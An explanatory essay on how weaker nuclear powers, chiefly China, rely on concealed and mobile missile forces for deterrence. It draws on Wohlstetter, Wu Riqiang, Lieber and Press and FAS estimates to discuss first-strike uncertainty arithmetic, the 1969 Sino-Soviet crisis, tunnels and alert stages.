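# Concealment as a nuclear deterrent: how weaker nuclear powers rely on hidden forces, and what AI-assisted sensing could change

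## What does it mean to deter by staying hidden?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat works only if some of the weapons would survive the attack. A state can ensure this by building many weapons, burying them under concrete or hiding them, and weaker nuclear powers have relied on hiding them. For most of its nuclear history, China had a force that the United States might have been able to destroy in a single strike if it had known where every missile was. North Korea has such a force today. Because the United States cannot be sure it knows where every missile is, an attack would risk the loss of American cities in retaliation.

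### Striking first and striking second

A *disarming strike* is an attack meant to destroy all or nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. It is the most ambitious form of *counterforce*, which means targeting an enemy's weapons and command system rather than its cities. A *second strike* is retaliation with whatever weapons survive.

In the late 1950s many Western writers assumed that a handful of hydrogen bombs would deter anyone. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even with ten thousand missiles, the Soviet Union would not be sane to attack a country with ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay from the American defence research institute RAND, replied that Rovere was counting bombs that the attack would destroy. Wohlstetter estimated that even if the ten bombers were at ten separate sites, each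 in an extremely strong shelter, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack on it. Deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack, and the size of the arsenal beforehand is a poor guide to that ability.

Survival was only one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. A force has to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its target. Concealment helps a force survive the attack, but it can make the force less safe in peacetime and orders harder to deliver, since crews scattered in hiding are harder to supervise and contact.

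Counterforce depends on knowing the number and location of enemy forces, and concealment hides both from an attacker. A year later, RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, by Wohlstetter and a colleague, called for a much larger American effort to gather this information before any war began.

### Silos, trucks and submarines

A missile silo is a hardened underground shaft. It cannot move, so once a rival has found it, it survives only if the rival's warheads are too few or too inaccurate to destroy it. Silos have become easier to destroy. In a 2017 policy brief for International Security, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017.

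A mobile launcher, or transporter erector launcher (TEL), is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile. It is easier to destroy than a silo, so its survival depends on the attacker not knowing where it is when the warhead arrives. A submarine also depends on staying hidden, and deep water and quiet machinery help hide it. Deep water alone is not enough. Lieber and Press point out that during parts of the Cold War the US Navy trailed every Soviet missile submarine that put to sea.

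Some rough arithmetic shows how hiding differs from hardening. Suppose a country keeps its missiles in twenty silos. China had about twenty intercontinental missiles in the mid-to-late 1990s, according to Fravel and Medeiros, two American specialists on China's military. Suppose also that each incoming warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its silo, independently of the others. If the attacker fires one warhead at each silo, two silos survive on average. With two warheads per silo, the chance of destroying each silo rises to 1 − 0.1², or 99 per cent, and the chance of destroying all twenty is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. An attacker with more warheads can raise that chance further.

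If the twenty missiles are on trucks instead, the attacker has to find them first. If it has a 90 per cent chance of knowing where each truck is, and destroys every truck it has located, its chance of getting all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Firing more warheads at the located trucks would not improve those odds. The attacker would need better information, or enough warheads to blanket every place where a truck might be. But this calculation assumes that the trucks are located independently of one another, which makes the defender's force look safer than it is. Real launchers share garrisons and radio networks, so one intelligence success could expose many of them together.

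### How certain must retaliation be?

*Minimum deterrence* means deterring with the smallest force thought able to do unacceptable damage in return. *Assured retaliation* emphasizes survival, so the state must be able to hit back even after a worst-case surprise attack. Fravel and Medeiros (2010) thought assured retaliation best described the aims of Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, who wanted a few survivable weapons and not the capacity to fight a nuclear war. They also found that China left "survivable" and "unacceptable damage" undefined for decades, while its missiles were kept in caves and needed long preparation before launch.

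*Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013) uses a stricter definition. Wu Riqiang, a missile designer turned political scientist in Beijing, counts retaliation as assured only if some weapons would survive a surprise attack and remain usable, even with no early warning and the force at its ordinary level of alert. China did not meet that standard, and on Wu's account its leaders did not insist on meeting it. They relied on *first-strike uncertainty*, an attacker's doubt that a disarming strike would destroy every weapon. This account conflicts less with Fravel and Medeiros's than it seems to, because they describe China's aim and Wu describes what its force could do.

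Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled China's nuclear exchanges with the Soviet Union in 1984 and with the United States in 2000 and 2010, and judged China's ability to retaliate "far from assured". Wu infers that China sets a very low bar for effective deterrence. This seems a fair inference about China's own standard, but so low a bar might not stop a determined attacker. Neither rival attacked in those years, but that doesn't prove they were held back by doubt about whether China could retaliate.

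### What a state can hide

*Opacity* means deliberately keeping secret where a state's nuclear forces are, how many it has and how ready they are. Israel's policy is different because it refuses to confirm that it has nuclear weapons at all. Oliker, Stärk and colleagues (2023) call this an open international secret in *Truth or Dare*.

Secrecy about location matters most, because an attacker cannot aim at a launcher without knowing where it is. Secrecy about numbers helps protect a force even after a rival has found most of it. An attacker that has found twenty launchers can stop looking if it knows there are only twenty, but not if there may be twenty-five. Revealing a rough figure does little harm, however. In a chapter of Li and Zhao's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016), Wu argued that China could safely announce a ceiling of about 300 warheads, the upper end of estimates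 at the time, because no one could plan a disarming strike from that figure. Revealing an exact count, with storage and deployment sites, would be dangerous. The physicist Li Bin, one of the book's editors, expects that as Chinese weapons become better at surviving, they will depend on ambiguity about location and less on ambiguity about number.

A state can also hide how ready its forces are. Wu wrote in 2013 that China stored nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. A rival that knew how long crews needed to join the two would know how long it had to attack. Wu thinks adversaries seldom have such intelligence and probably assume that any deployed missile works. If so, secrecy can make a young force look more capable than it is. Wu's history of the Chinese programme suggests that units could not launch on their own until many years after the first deployments.

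A state may also be vague about when it would use nuclear weapons, whether or not it hides its forces. China hides its launchers but has pledged unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons first, a policy known as *no first use*. Russia has disclosed far more about its long-range forces, under treaties with the United States, but is vague about what would provoke it to use nuclear weapons. Mahnken and Evans (2019), in *Ambiguity, Risk, and Limited Great Power Conflict*, interpret this vagueness as a deliberate way to make Washington keep its distance in Europe. They doubt that any declared policy, including China's pledge, can be fully trusted once two great powers are at war. They also point out that some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an attacker trying to hit conventional forces may destroy part of the nuclear deterrent by mistake.

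A hidden force can deter only if adversaries know it exists. China paraded nuclear missiles through Beijing in 1984, 1999, 2009 and 2015, and Wu thinks publicity about the names and flight tests of new missiles helps the deterrent. Foreign analysts learn from this publicity that a missile exists and roughly what it can do, but not where it is.

### Four routes to assured retaliation

Wu names four ways a state could make its retaliation certain or nearly certain, and each requires something that a poor or cautious government may not have.

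A nuclear power can build so many weapons that losing any one of them hardly matters. The superpowers did this, with arsenals far larger than the roughly 240 warheads that outside analysts credited to China in 2011. Or it can build very quiet submarines and keep at least one on patrol at all times, as Britain and France do. China lacked the engineering for this, and American naval intelligence judged both of its first two classes of missile submarine to be noisy.

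Silos can also serve as a deterrent if the state adopts *launch on warning*, which means firing after it detects an incoming attack but before the attack lands. The silos then don't have to survive the attack, but the state needs sensors that can detect it in time. Wu calls this method dangerous because a false alarm could trigger a launch.

The remaining option is to keep mobile launchers moving at random, so that there is no garrison to strike. Wu considers this very hard to do in practice. Weaker states usually keep their launchers in garrison and send them out only for training or in a crisis, so a surprise attack could catch them there. Tunnels help, but an attacker can collapse the entrances and trap the missiles inside. Wohlstetter had already objected to road-mobile missiles in 1958, arguing that truck convoys on European roads would raise the risk of accidents and trouble the host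 governments. He also argued that scattering a force over more bases stopped being worthwhile past a certain point, because an extra base cost far more than the extra enemy weapon needed to hit it.

Money and skill explain only part of China's choice. Wu argues that China's leaders could have put the existing force on alert but didn't, because they ranked political control of the weapons above their chances of survival. Wu made this argument in 2013, and the Chinese force has grown a great deal since.

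A state that takes none of these routes has to rely on doubt to deter an attack. Wu argues that doubt restrains states in two ways. A leader who is unsure of destroying the rival's entire nuclear force will find it very hard to order an attack. Each side also tends to overestimate the other's power to retaliate while knowing the faults of its own, so both hold back. Oliker and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they add that a rival may instead decide that the secrecy hides weakness and grow bolder. Wohlstetter criticized some commentators of his day for taking comfort in the uncertainties of nuclear war without asking whether the attacker or the defender faced them. The defender's uncertainty about the enemy gives no protection, and an attacker can choose when to strike and study the defender's weak points for years beforehand.

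### Why the superpowers could show their silos

By contrast, Wu notes, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed under the START I treaty of 1991 to exchange the numbers and locations of their strategic forces, including geographic coordinates and site diagrams. Each also agreed not to interfere with the other's monitoring satellites or hide what those satellites were meant to monitor. Anyone can find their silos on Google Earth. China's silos did not show up there when Wu wrote in 2013, though Wu acknowledged that American reconnaissance satellites might well have found them.

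Both superpowers could be this open because enough of either force would have survived an attack even if the other side had seen it. Lieber and Press think that new technology has since changed the situation, but they agree that the later Cold War was a stalemate. Even then, neither superpower told the other where its submarines were patrolling, because a submarine loses its protection once its position is known.

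China's position was different. Mahnken and Evans put its arsenal at about 280 warheads in 2019, compared with roughly 3,800 for the United States. Disclosing the locations of such a small force would sacrifice much of its deterrent value, and many Chinese scholars conclude that transparency favours the strong. Their argument is convincing on locations but weaker on warhead totals, about which Wu himself thought China could disclose more. Richer powers are not consistent about disclosing totals either. Britain, which relies on submarines for its deterrent, decided in 2021 to stop publishing the size of its stockpile.

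### How doubt wears away

A hidden force can become more vulnerable to a disarming strike when a rival learns where more of its launchers are, even if they are as numerous and well camouflaged as before. Lieber and Press described this trend in the International Security brief. They listed better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors, faster data processing and artificial intelligence among the advances contributing to it. They expected weaker states to struggle to keep their forces secure, but also wrote that finding mobile launchers remained a major challenge. Li Bin had argued similarly that commercial satellite images had already made some kinds of concealment pointless.

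A state that relies on hidden forces will find it hard to tell how much concealment it has lost. Engineers can test whether a silo door withstands a blast, but the state has no comparable test for secrecy, because a rival that has found its launchers has every reason to keep quiet about it. The state's leaders may therefore overestimate or underestimate what the rival can find, and they will act on what they believe. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that threats to China's ability to strike back could press it to enlarge its force or to replace its existing strategy with one such as launch on warning.

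## How much doubt must an attacker feel?

Strategists disagree about how much doubt about destroying every weapon is enough to deter an attacker. Some think even a slight chance of losing a city would deter anyone. Others think a strong power could strike, or at least make threats, if it judged the risk small.

### From existential deterrence to first-strike uncertainty

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, coined the term *existential deterrence*. As Wu recounts, Bundy argued in 1983 that nuclear war would remain overwhelmingly unattractive as long as no leader could believe a strike would completely disarm the other side. He was writing about the superpowers and assumed that both had forces that could survive an attack. Two years later, the historian Marc Trachtenberg dropped that assumption, arguing that the mere existence of nuclear weapons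 makes leaders cautious because any armed conflict might escalate.

Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, said in a remark quoted by Wu that the Russians would be deterred if American retaliation were just 5 per cent credible, while the Europeans would not feel safe unless it were 95 per cent credible. He was referring to America's willingness to retaliate, but an adversary may also doubt whether a weaker power's weapons would survive. If a force has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its leaders would then use it, the attacker faces a 25 per cent chance of retaliation.

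The political scientist Devin Hagerty introduced the term "first-strike uncertainty" in *Nuclear deterrence in South Asia*, a 1995–96 article on the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan. Hagerty argued that a seed of doubt in the minds of the attacker's leaders was enough to deter an attack, and observed that no leader of a nuclear state had ever struck first where nuclear retaliation was possible. The attacks on Iraq's nuclear facilities in 1981 and 1991 carried no risk of nuclear retaliation.

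Fetter (1996), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the 1990 Indo-Pakistani Crisis*, replied that this record was too short to settle anything. The Space Shuttle's 24 successful missions before the Challenger disaster had not shown that it was safe. Fetter also doubted that secrecy reliably makes an attacker cautious. U.S. military enthusiasm for preventive war fell sharply as the Soviet nuclear force became less opaque. American officers apparently became more cautious as they learned more about the force they faced.

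Wu accepts that doubt can deter but thinks there must be enough of it. Wu treats first-strike uncertainty as the probability that an attacker will suffer nuclear retaliation. That probability was barely above zero after China's first nuclear test in 1964 and would reach 100 per cent if retaliation were assured. The threshold for deterrence lies somewhere in between, and Wu looks for it by examining when Chinese, Soviet and American leaders changed their minds about China's force.

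### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose an attack destroys each of *n* launchers with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is *q*ⁿ, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *q*ⁿ. Here *q* is the chance that the attacker finds a given launcher, reaches it before it moves and hits it.

With *q* at 0.95, the attacker has a 36 per cent chance of destroying all of 20 launchers. Against 100 launchers the chance is 0.6 per cent, and five survive on average. The table gives the value of *q* an attacker needs to keep the chance that any launcher survives down to a given level.

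| Chance of any survivor that the attacker will accept | *q* needed against 20 launchers | *q* needed against 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.95% | 99.99% |
| 5% | 99.74% | 99.95% |
| 10% | 99.47% | 99.89% |
| 50% | 96.59% | 99.31% |

An attacker facing 100 launchers must be able to destroy each one with better than 99 per cent reliability to have even a 50 per cent chance of destroying them all. A cautious attacker who wants a 90 per cent chance needs about 99.9 per cent reliability. A planner could hardly verify such a figure in peacetime, because even distinguishing 99.9 per cent from 99 per cent would take hundreds of realistic trials against launchers whose crews were trying to hide.

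Missile defence would reduce the share of launchers an attacker needs to destroy. If an attack destroys 90 per cent of launchers on average and defences then stop half of the missiles that get away, the effective *q* rises to 0.95. Wu points out that nobody has historical evidence of how much doubt is enough to deter an attacker with missile defences.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. Suppose an attacker facing 100 known launchers has reached a *q* of 0.999, and so expects a 90 per cent chance of complete success. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance that its analysts have missed a tunnel complex holding ten more launchers. The chance of complete success falls to 72 per cent. If the complex exists, all ten of its launchers survive, and the attacker faces far heavier retaliation than it would from a single missile.

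Shared weaknesses can hurt the defender just as badly. If a defender has 20 launchers, each with an even chance of escaping, and their fates are independent, the attacker has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of destroying them all. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the attacker has broken into the radio network that directs every launcher, and can follow them all, the chance of complete success rises to about one in ten. An attacker that has broken in knows that its own odds are far better than that, while the defender may still believe they are one in a million.

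In the extreme case, where all the launchers survive or are destroyed together, the chance of complete success is *q*. If *q* is 0.95, the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying every launcher, whether there are 20 or 100. Building more launchers therefore adds little doubt if they all depend on the same network or the same few launch sites.

### China's weapons and the crisis of 1969

China's early nuclear history is the best available test of how much doubt is enough to deter an attacker, because its force began so weak and faced two hostile superpowers. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Moscow then offered to negotiate while hinting that it might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's nuclear facilities. According to CNA, an American defence research organisation, Beijing at first dismissed these threats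 but changed its view after 27 August, when the CIA director, Richard Helms, told the press that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China.

The threats had some substance. Wu cites Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected and wrote in his memoir that the Soviet defence minister argued in the Politburo for unrestricted use of nuclear weapons against China. In late August American intelligence noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which can be a sign of preparation for an attack. Most of China's top leaders left Beijing. On 17 October Marshal Lin Biao put all Chinese forces on alert, including the missile force. Wu knows of no other time that China's nuclear forces went on alert.

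China then had two H-6 medium bombers and a small number of DF-2 missiles. The DF-2 needed fixed support facilities and burned liquid oxygen, which crews could not store in the missile. *Communist China's Strategic Weapons Program*, an American intelligence estimate of the late 1960s, also counted two operational bombers, with perhaps a few thermonuclear weapons. A former Soviet intelligence officer later recalled that Moscow had not feared China's nuclear potential. China's leaders don't seem to have trusted it either. Premier Zhou Enlai, meeting the Soviet premier at Beijing airport in September, promised resistance "to the end" but did not mention nuclear retaliation.

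Accounts differ on why the Soviet Union did not attack. John Lewis and Xue Litai, historians of China's nuclear programme, credit China's nuclear weapons. Wu (2013), in *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*, credits "people's war", China's strategy of wearing down an invader through long popular resistance. Shevchenko recalled a Soviet marshal saying that a large nuclear strike would mean world war and a limited one would lead to endless guerrilla fighting. A defector's memoir and one intelligence officer's recollections are weak evidence about Soviet decisions, though Zhou's silence on retaliation supports Wu. Whatever the reason, having a few deliverable bombs did not protect China from nuclear threats.

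### How American judgements changed

In 1971 American officials were asking much the same question as Wu. The State Department's *Minutes of Senior Review Group Meeting* record a discussion of nuclear policy in Asia chaired by Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. Kissinger asked when China would have enough weapons "to make us think twice before launching a nuclear attack". David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, thought the United States could launch a pre-emptive attack for some time yet, but would have to keep re-examining the option as China's force grew. He added that they were discussing whether the United States had the capability, not whether it should use it.

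On 13 August that year Kissinger told the National Security Council that the United States had no disarming capability against the Soviet Union but did have "some" against China. The Nixon Library's *Tape Subject Log* (2024) lists Nixon, the defence secretary and Helms among those present. According to Wu, Kissinger added that "we can use it to regulate their actions in local situations". He evidently thought this capability could be useful without a strike.

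American confidence soon faded. China had begun to deploy the DF-3, a missile with storable fuel and a range of 2,650 kilometres. In July 1973 Kissinger's aide Philip Odeen summarized that year's intelligence estimate for him in *China's Strategic Attack Programs* (Odeen, 1973). He reported that China had about a hundred bombers and missiles, which could survive well enough to provide "the beginnings of a credible retaliatory capability" against the Soviet Union. Wu dates the first such American judgement to 1974, at least a year too late.

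*China's Strategic Attack Programs* (1974), an estimate by the CIA and other agencies published by the State Department, went a little further, describing China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union as "modest but credible". The agencies thought China had made its force somewhat harder to destroy through concealment, mobility and hardening. But its missiles still took several hours to prepare, and China had no effective way to detect an incoming missile attack.

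Wu concludes that surprisingly little doubt is enough to deter an attacker. About 25 DF-3s, each needing around four hours of preparation and a convoy of service trucks, were enough to change American and Soviet minds. In Wu's account, a state can deter a rival if it has missiles that can reach something the rival values and can move and hide them. Wu leaves out hardening, arguing that it makes little difference against a much stronger attacker.

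The documents support a weaker conclusion. The DF-3 was less mobile in practice than Wu's account implies, since Odeen reported 25 to 40 of them at fixed sites, usually in deep tunnels. The American judgement also concerned retaliation against the Soviet Union. China could not yet strike the continental United States, only American bases and allied cities in Asia. Soviet intelligence estimates from the time are not available, so the evidence on the Soviet side is a later article by a Russian military scholar. And an estimate of what a rival can probably do doesn't show that the president would otherwise have attacked, particularly in years when Washington was improving its relations with Beijing.

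### When China came to trust its own force

American analysts supposed in 1974 that China's leaders already considered their deterrent credible. They based this partly on a slowdown in the Chinese programme, which they thought might reflect a greater sense of security. Wu, drawing on Chinese memoirs and official histories, dates the leaders' confidence to about ten years later.

Zhou had warned that the missile force might become an "empty shell". The force made its first launch without outside technicians in 1977. Until about 1980 it could not operate its missiles for half of each year, because experienced soldiers left the service and recruits had to learn the work. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping was still talking about China's "very few symbolic atomic bombs" and relying on people's war, as Zhou had in 1969. The force entered combat duty in 1984, and Chinese officials then began to speak of an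 ability to retaliate. By then American intelligence estimated that China had about 110 DF-3s and ten longer-range missiles.

Wu's evidence on this point is better than that of the American analysts, who were guessing at Chinese beliefs from a distance. Wu attributes the ten-year gap to foreign analysts' habit of assuming that any deployed missile worked. Those analysts could also be badly wrong about future forces. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, notes that early estimates had China fielding intercontinental missiles by 1971, years before it did. Such errors helped China while its force was weak, but China could not depend on them for protection, because better intelligence could have corrected them at any time.

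### Goldstein against Lieber and Press

Two accounts of China's deterrent represent the extremes of the debate. Avery Goldstein, an American specialist on China, argued in 2000 that China's force was weak but could still deter by leaving an attacker unsure of success. Lieber and Press argued in 2006 that the United States could disarm China and use that ability for coercion. Wu rejects both, arguing that Goldstein is too optimistic about how well small doubts deter and that Lieber and Press assume perfect American intelligence.

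The two sides are partly arguing about different numbers. Lieber and Press's case depends on *q*, the chance of destroying each launcher, while Goldstein's depends on how large a chance of failure a leader would tolerate. Both could be right if the United States had a good chance of disarming China but no president would ever try.

Wu's objection to Lieber and Press is strong, because an attacker has to account for launchers it has never seen, not only those on its target list. Lieber and Press later acknowledged that mobile launchers were hard to find. The historical record fits poorly with Goldstein's argument. In 1969 slight doubt did not stop Soviet leaders from considering a strike, and in 1971 Kissinger saw a partial disarming capability as a means of influence. Doubt about a strike's success may be enough to prevent the strike while leaving the weaker state open to threats. A threat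 can work even if the leader making it isn't sure the strike would succeed, as long as the other side fears it might.

### Does the threshold depend on the stakes?

A simple model suggests that the doubt needed to deter an attacker depends on the stakes. Let *L* be the attacker's loss from retaliation and *C* its loss from holding back, measured on the same scale. A leader who weighs only average outcomes will strike if the chance of retaliation, 1 − *q*ⁿ, is less than *C*/*L*. If losing a city would be a hundred times worse than giving way in the dispute, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter. If it would be only twice as bad, deterrence takes a 50 per cent chance.

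In the estimate published by the State Department, American analysts made a similar judgement about China. They thought its ability to deter a nuclear attack would be "marginal if the stakes were high", because it depended on Soviet fears for a few cities in Siberia and the Far East. They also thought that even a future force of about 30 intercontinental missiles might fail to deter Moscow if the stakes were very high.

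Few disputes come near that level. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 model of crises between nuclear powers, assumes a dispute that matters to both sides but not enough for either to launch a deliberate nuclear first strike. The danger comes from the conventional forces each side deploys, which affect both the local balance of power and the risk of nuclear war. Goldstein's low threshold is therefore plausible for ordinary disputes.

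A strike that would leave some enemy missiles intact can still appeal to a leader who believes that nuclear war is coming anyway, because the alternative is to wait for the enemy's full attack. With *q* at 0.9, a strike against 20 missiles will probably fail to destroy them all, but on average it leaves two to hit the attacker's country instead of 20. Strategists use the term *damage limitation* for reducing the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do by destroying them before launch or intercepting them. Fetter notes that in 1961 the American military expected a massive pre-emptive strike to let the United States "prevail", even though it expected part of the Soviet long-range force to hit America. Some officers recommended such an attack.

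A small nuclear force can give both sides a reason to strike first. At a 1971 meeting recorded by the State Department, Kissinger worried that China might take the use of even battlefield nuclear weapons as the start of a disarming strike, and fire first. He called it a paradox that the United States might have to strike pre-emptively because China's force was so small. Packard agreed that any battlefield use would require destroying China's strategic force at the same time. Bruce Clarke of the CIA thought China would probably attack pre-emptively if it was in danger of losing that force.

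## How does China keep its nuclear forces hard to find?

China bases its mobile missiles at garrisons, most of which outside researchers have mapped. The missiles become hard to find once their crews hide them in tunnels or in the countryside, but they have to come into the open again to fire. An attacker therefore has the best chance of destroying them before a crisis begins, and that chance falls as the crews disperse.

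Wu pieced this routine together in 2013 from Chinese newspapers and military books. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), is a more recent account. FAS is a research organisation that tracks nuclear arsenals through satellite images, official statements and conversations with officials.

### From garrison to launch site

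The People's Liberation Army Rocket Force, known until 2016 as the Second Artillery, runs China's land-based missiles. Kristensen and colleagues count about 45 brigades and publish their coordinates. They estimate that about 34 of these have nuclear-capable ballistic missile launchers or soon will. Chinese military construction follows standard patterns, so an analyst who has learned the layout of one base can recognise others. Analysts can also roughly count launchers from the size of their garages. The 647 Brigade at Zhangye, for example, has two new garages with twelve bays each, enough for 24 launchers. But photographs can't show whether a launcher is inside a roofed garage or whether a closed missile canister contains a warhead.

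The routine begins with *strategic warning*, which Wu defines as signs that another nuclear power is preparing to attack. Chinese leaders would have to judge those signs using intelligence and the political situation at the time.

If the warning comes in time, a unit can wait out the attack in its tunnel, then roll the missile out and fire. Or it can drive to a concealed site, wait under camouflage, and move to a launch site when the order arrives.

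Driving exposes a launcher because it travels with support vehicles, and a line of heavy trucks is easier to recognise than a single one. The launch unit of the DF-21, for years China's main regional nuclear missile, had six vehicles: the launcher and trucks for fire control, power, power distribution, aiming and inspection. The Diplomat's *China Expands Missile Forces in Tibetan Plateau* (2025) reported launchers and support vehicles near a new missile complex at Golmud. People on the ground can see launchers too. A 2026 video was said to show three launchers for a newer missile, the DF-27, driving through a city, and analysts then traced the footage to a location south of Beijing.

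When launcher crews receive word that a satellite is about to pass overhead, they stop and put up camouflage, according to a 2006 article in the Chinese military's newspaper cited by Wu. This works against satellites whose orbits China knows, as long as the gaps between passes leave enough time to drive somewhere. With more satellites overhead, a convoy would spend more of its time parked. Chinese news reports also describe camouflage good enough to defeat the naked eye and China's own reconnaissance aircraft and satellites, but this is weaker evidence that it would defeat American sensors, which are the ones that matter.

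The missiles move last to the launch site. In Wu's account, they could fire only from points surveyed beforehand, so an enemy that found and destroyed all of those points would leave China with intact missiles it could not fire. Wu raises this only as a theoretical possibility, but some launch positions are visible. Kristensen and colleagues describe a March 2022 exercise in which about 24 launchers used a string of new pads along a valley road.

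China has since made dispersal easier. Wu listed poor off-road mobility as a weakness of the DF-31 and DF-31A, China's first road-mobile intercontinental missiles. Seven brigades now have the DF-31AG, whose eight-axle launcher handles rough ground better, so an attacker has a larger area to search. Crew members also learn one another's jobs. A driver, for example, knows how to launch the missile.

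### The "Underground Great Wall"

Chinese state television showed parts of the missile force's tunnels in 2008. The following year a Chinese military newspaper reported that the force, then called the Second Artillery, had dug more than 5,000 kilometres of tunnels, and the network became known as the "Underground Great Wall".

The rock overhead protects a launcher from blast and hides which part of the tunnel it is in. Wu adds that China can place missiles between two mountains, or on the far side of one, so that the terrain obstructs a direct hit. The entrances are harder to hide. Kristensen and colleagues saw two new ones under construction in March 2026 at Yumen, one of China's new silo fields. The Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* identified tunnels at a training area near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia, that might conceal launch units or the loading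 of missiles. If an attacker blocks the entrances it knows about, the crew needs an undiscovered exit, or the time and equipment to dig out.

The disclosures started an argument about how many weapons the tunnels held. Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist teaching at Georgetown University, had his students collect satellite images, Chinese military writings and news reports about the tunnels. Their work became public in 2011. Karber suggested that a system that large might hide as many as 3,000 warheads, more than ten times the usual outside estimate. According to Wu, the Russian general Viktor Yesin also believed that China had thousands.

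Wu called these claims baseless and replied with a calculation about *fissile material*, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that make a nuclear explosion possible. Outside experts estimated at the time that China had 1.8 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium and 16 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Wu assumed that a thermonuclear warhead needs 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The plutonium would be enough for 450 warheads and the uranium for 640. Allowing for a large reserve of material, Wu put the arsenal at roughly 200 to 300 warheads. Three thousand warheads would have needed 12 tonnes of plutonium, six to seven times what China was thought to have.

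This argument is better at ruling out very large numbers than at estimating the actual one. By 2023 the outside estimate of China's plutonium had risen to about 2.9 tonnes, even though the Pentagon doesn't think China has made large quantities for weapons since the early 1990s. The estimate for uranium had fallen to about 14 tonnes. On Wu's assumptions, that much uranium would be enough for only 560 warheads, but Kristensen and colleagues think China already has about 620 and could reach roughly 1,000 with the material it has. Chinese warheads probably use less material than Wu supposed. Even so, dividing the plutonium among 3,000 warheads would leave less than a kilogram for each.

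Karber's inference was also flawed because the length of a tunnel network is weak evidence of how many missiles are in it. A state with few missiles has the most reason to give each one many places to hide.

Official estimates have also been too high. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that China had 150 to 360 warheads and projected more than 800 by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate that year was in the low 200s. Kristensen and colleagues warn that governments tend to assume the worst about secretive arsenals, and that analysts outside government can end up citing one another's guesses.

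Secrecy can lead a rival to overestimate a force as well as lose track of it. An inflated estimate may make the rival more cautious about attacking, but it also gives the rival more reason to build weapons. China's officials call the Pentagon's recent figures exaggerated, but they would struggle to correct them because the government has barely acknowledged the new silos and has never published its own total.

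### Warheads in the mountains

China keeps the warheads that are not with its missiles at regional sites and in a hardened central depot in the Qinling mountains. One Rocket Force base looks after the central stockpile. Each of the six missile-operating bases has an "equipment inspection" unit, which stores, manages and transports the warheads for that region's brigades. Other regiments may move them to the brigades by road and rail. An attacker could therefore watch for warheads on the move in a crisis, as well as for launchers.

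Accounts differ on where crews attach warheads to missiles. Wu, relying on Chinese news reports, described soldiers doing this at the launch site and practising to do it quickly. Kristensen and colleagues cite a 2026 study saying that crews do it at the regional base for most brigades, and at the silos for the new silo fields. Chinese practice may have changed between the two accounts, or the news reports may have described only training.

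Storing warheads separately from missiles guards against accidental launch, but it makes the deterrent depend heavily on strategic warning. Wu thought a surprise attack unlikely but accepted that China's forces would not have time to prepare for one. Kristensen and colleagues are less worried because they expect any nuclear attack to follow a period of tension, perhaps a conventional war. They also call it "impossible" for even a large nuclear power to prevent some retaliation from launchers in tunnels spread across such a large mountainous area. "Impossible" is too strong, because they offer no calculation and a missile that survives behind a collapsed entrance, or without its warhead, can't be used to retaliate until someone reaches it.

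Analysts have described six stages through which Chinese nuclear forces would pass on the way to a launch:

1. Standing war preparedness, the day-to-day condition.
2. Class 3 alert, when missile bases speed up launch preparations and tighten security.
3. Class 2 alert, when the bases, including their air defences and ground crews, go to maximum readiness.
4. Class 1 alert, when designated base commanders receive authority to launch once a formal order reaches them from the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body.
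5. A preparatory order, which gives the timing and sends mobile units to their launch sites.
6. The formal order to launch.

Mobile units enter their launch sites only at the fifth stage, which limits their time in the open. But they need working communications to receive the last two orders, and by then they may already have been attacked.

The Chinese government publishes a much vaguer version. In a report for the April 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it described a "moderate" level of alert in normal times, a higher one under nuclear threat and a counterstrike after an attack. It gave no times or numbers, so foreign readers can't tell from the report how quickly the force can become more ready.

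### One launcher, two kinds of warhead

The DF-26 can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Its range of about 4,000 kilometres is enough to reach the American bases on Guam, and it appears to have replaced the DF-21 as China's regional nuclear missile. China had 18 DF-26 launchers in 2018 and has about 300 now. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the whole force has perhaps 100 nuclear warheads, so most of the launchers probably have conventional missions.

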